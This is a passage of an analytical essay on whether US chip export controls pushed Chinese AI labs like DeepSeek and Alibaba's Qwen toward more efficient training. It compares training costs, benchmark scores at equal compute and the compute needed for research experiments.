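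Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, and V3 came close to US models that were seven to ten months older. At that rate, V3 should have cost 2.2 to 3.2 times less than Sonnet. Amodei also judged V3 to be worse by a factor of about two in cost, so it should have cost 4.5 to 6.3 times less. (Amodei rounded this up to about eight.) If Sonnet cost $30 million, it cost 5.4 times as much as V3, which cost $5.6 million. That is within the expected range.

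This result depends on the factor of two, without which V3 cost roughly half what the trend predicted. On Epoch AI's index, the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130, its October 2024 update 134, and the March 2025 update of V3 136.5. These scores show no shortfall for V3, but its update came three months after the original model, and Amodei relied partly on Anthropic's own tests and on practical programming. V3 could therefore have been on the trend or modestly ahead of it. The figures don't support the popular idea that DeepSeek matched US models for a hundredth of the cost.

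Being on the trend doesn't rule out an effect of the controls either. If Liang was right that Chinese labs were four times less efficient than the best foreign ones in mid-2024, a Chinese lab that reached the trend by December had improved unusually fast. A shortage of chips might have contributed, as might published US research or DeepSeek's own talent, the explanation Amodei prefers.

Amodei also said that DeepSeek was not much more resource-constrained than US labs, citing reports that it had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. But according to the unconfirmed minutes of the 2026 investor meeting, it had the equivalent of only about 20,000, most of them new. Weaker H20s in the earlier count could explain part of the difference. Amodei also has a stake in the question because he heads a competitor.

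Some of the apparent efficiency may also have come from US models. Osmonbekov reports that US security agencies allege that distillation allowed DeepSeek to understate V3's training cost. If so, part of the saving came from compute that a US company had already paid for.

### Scarcity and efficiency outside China

Small labs everywhere are short of compute and look for ways to save it, even where export controls don't restrict them. Mistral, a French start-up that could buy any Nvidia chip, released a mixture-of-experts model in December 2023, five months before DeepSeek-V2. Keller Jordan and colleagues in the United States developed the Muon optimiser in small experiments.

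The leading US labs also work on efficiency, and they would save more money from it. A method that cuts training compute by 20% would have saved OpenAI about $100 million on its final runs in 2024, but DeepSeek only about $1 million on V3. Amodei says frontier labs regularly find improvements that raise efficiency by a factor of 1.2, sometimes 2 and very occasionally 10. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses about 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token, a smaller share than DeepSeek-V3 uses.

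Supporters of the scarcity explanation can reply that US labs direct their effort differently. Osmonbekov quotes the analyst Brendan Burke as saying that Chinese labs found more efficient forms of attention because they had less compute, while US labs initially used more compute on an inefficient technique. This is plausible, but US labs publish too little about their recent designs for outsiders to check it.

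### Experiments also need compute

How much a shortage of chips slows the search for efficient methods depends on how large the experiments have to be.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the compute used to develop 36 pre-training improvements that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. For each one, Barnett added up the operations in the original paper's experiments. Researchers could have developed about half the improvements with no more than eight H100s. Nine took a negligible number of operations, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and so needed no full training run to test. Barnett concluded that export controls are unlikely to slow this kind of progress in rival countries.

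These figures understate what a lab needs. They leave out failed experiments, post-training, the unpublished work of closed US labs, and the later, larger tests that show whether an idea still works at scale. The number of operations used is also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical improvement in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations and about 1,000 H100s. That would be about 1% of DeepSeek's estimated fleet at the end of 2026, but a lab has to test many ideas to find a good one.

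Chinese researchers disagree about how much this matters. Liang reportedly told investors that exploratory research needs ideas and very few chips. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, Lin Junyang of Alibaba's Qwen team says US labs put a huge amount of their compute into next-generation research, while Chinese teams are relatively constrained. Both may be right, since a researcher can think of a new design without a large cluster but may need one to prove it works.

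A compute shortage may also affect which ideas researchers pursue. Barnett thinks tight limits could steer them towards methods that need less compute to develop and suit smaller models. According to Geopolitechs, Yao said Chinese teams execute efficiently but have too few people willing to bet on entirely new approaches. If the shortage encourages that caution, it could produce many efficiency gains and still delay a larger advance, such as reasoning models.

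### A comparison at equal compute

Epoch AI's data allow comparisons between Chinese and US models trained with about the same compute. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came out within two weeks of each other in the summer of 2025, and the Chinese model scored almost six points higher. The US frontier rose by 20 points in the nearly 14 months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so six points equal about four months of progress.

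The next table adds some other Chinese models of similar size from the same year.

| Model | Release in 2025 | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (US) | August | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 139.6 | 135.2–143.1 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.3 | 141.9–148.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, first version | April | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 139.4 | 134.2–141.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 141.8 | 139.0–143.8 |
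| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 138.5 | 135.1–143.0 |

The Chinese advantage depends on the choice of Chinese model. The first version of Qwen3-235B scored the same as gpt-oss-120b, and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored slightly lower with about a quarter less compute. The two Qwen versions differ in post-training, which could therefore explain the whole gap. Even the better Qwen version's interval overlaps slightly with that of gpt-oss-120b.

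Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b may not have used equal compute either. Epoch AI rates one estimate "confident" and the other "likely". If the errors are independent, either model could have used up to 13 times as much compute as the other. The estimate for gpt-oss-120b also looks odd. The model has about 5 billion active parameters, so the 6ND formula would imply 160 trillion training tokens, over four times as many as for Qwen3-235B. Either reinforcement learning took much of the compute or the estimate is too high.

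The companies also had different aims. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5 and designed it to be cheap to run, with less than a quarter of Qwen's active parameters. OpenAI was not trying to build the most capable model it could with that much training compute.

Even a large and certain Chinese advantage would not show that the controls had caused it. Showing causation would require many such pairs from before and after the controls, as well as models from small labs in countries that could buy any chip. Epoch AI lists the training compute of Mistral's leading 2025 model as unknown, so the most obvious comparison isn't possible.

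### Whether efficiency defeats the controls

According to AI Frontiers, US officials designed the October 2022 controls with scaling laws in mind, expecting that any country would need advanced chips to develop and use AI on a large scale. *Whack-a-Chip* argues that better software can overcome hardware-based limits. For the controls to have backfired, however, the gains from better software would have to exceed the losses the controls caused.

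If the controls divided a lab's compute by *k* and raised its efficiency by a factor of *m*, its effective compute was multiplied by *m*/*k*, which is a gain only if *m* is larger than *k*. The earlier rough comparison of spending and chips suggested a *k* of 1.4 to 1.9, so to offset the lost compute, the controls would have had to make Chinese methods 40–90% more efficient than they would otherwise have been.

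That is possible in principle. If methods normally become three times as efficient each year and the controls raised the Chinese rate to 3.5 times, the extra efficiency would reach 40% in just over two years and 90% in just over four, about as long as the controls have existed. But nobody has measured such an acceleration, and Moonshot's gain between Kimi K2 and K3 gives no evidence of one. The loss of compute would also grow over time if the controls slowed the growth of Chinese chip fleets.

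US labs can also adopt the published methods, in which case Chinese models improve but the gap between the two countries doesn't narrow.

Efficiency multiplies whatever compute a lab has, so it doesn't make chips less useful. A lab that applied Kimi K3's methods to a run the size of Grok 4's would have 20 to 40 times K3's effective compute. Amodei expects labs to spend any savings on training better models, not on buying fewer chips. Consistent with this, Fan and Li report that DeepSeek, well known for needing little compute, was raising money in 2026 partly to get more of it. Allen sees some merit in the view that the controls failed to restrain Chinese AI, but rejects the conclusion that developers don't need large numbers of advanced chips.

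The case against the controls is stronger if their purpose is to keep China below a fixed level of ability, such as the level needed for a particular weapon. If the compute needed for that level falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, slightly less than the lowest estimate for Kimi K3. A limit on chips can then only delay China in reaching that level. But China would reach it whoever invented the better methods, and would do so sooner if it could buy more chips.

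The controls could also harm US interests without making Chinese training more efficient. Jin and colleagues argue that uncertain access to US technology makes open models more valuable to China, and they find that researchers in both countries now use Chinese open models at similar rates. If that leads more of the world to build on Chinese models, the United States could lose influence while keeping its lead in compute.
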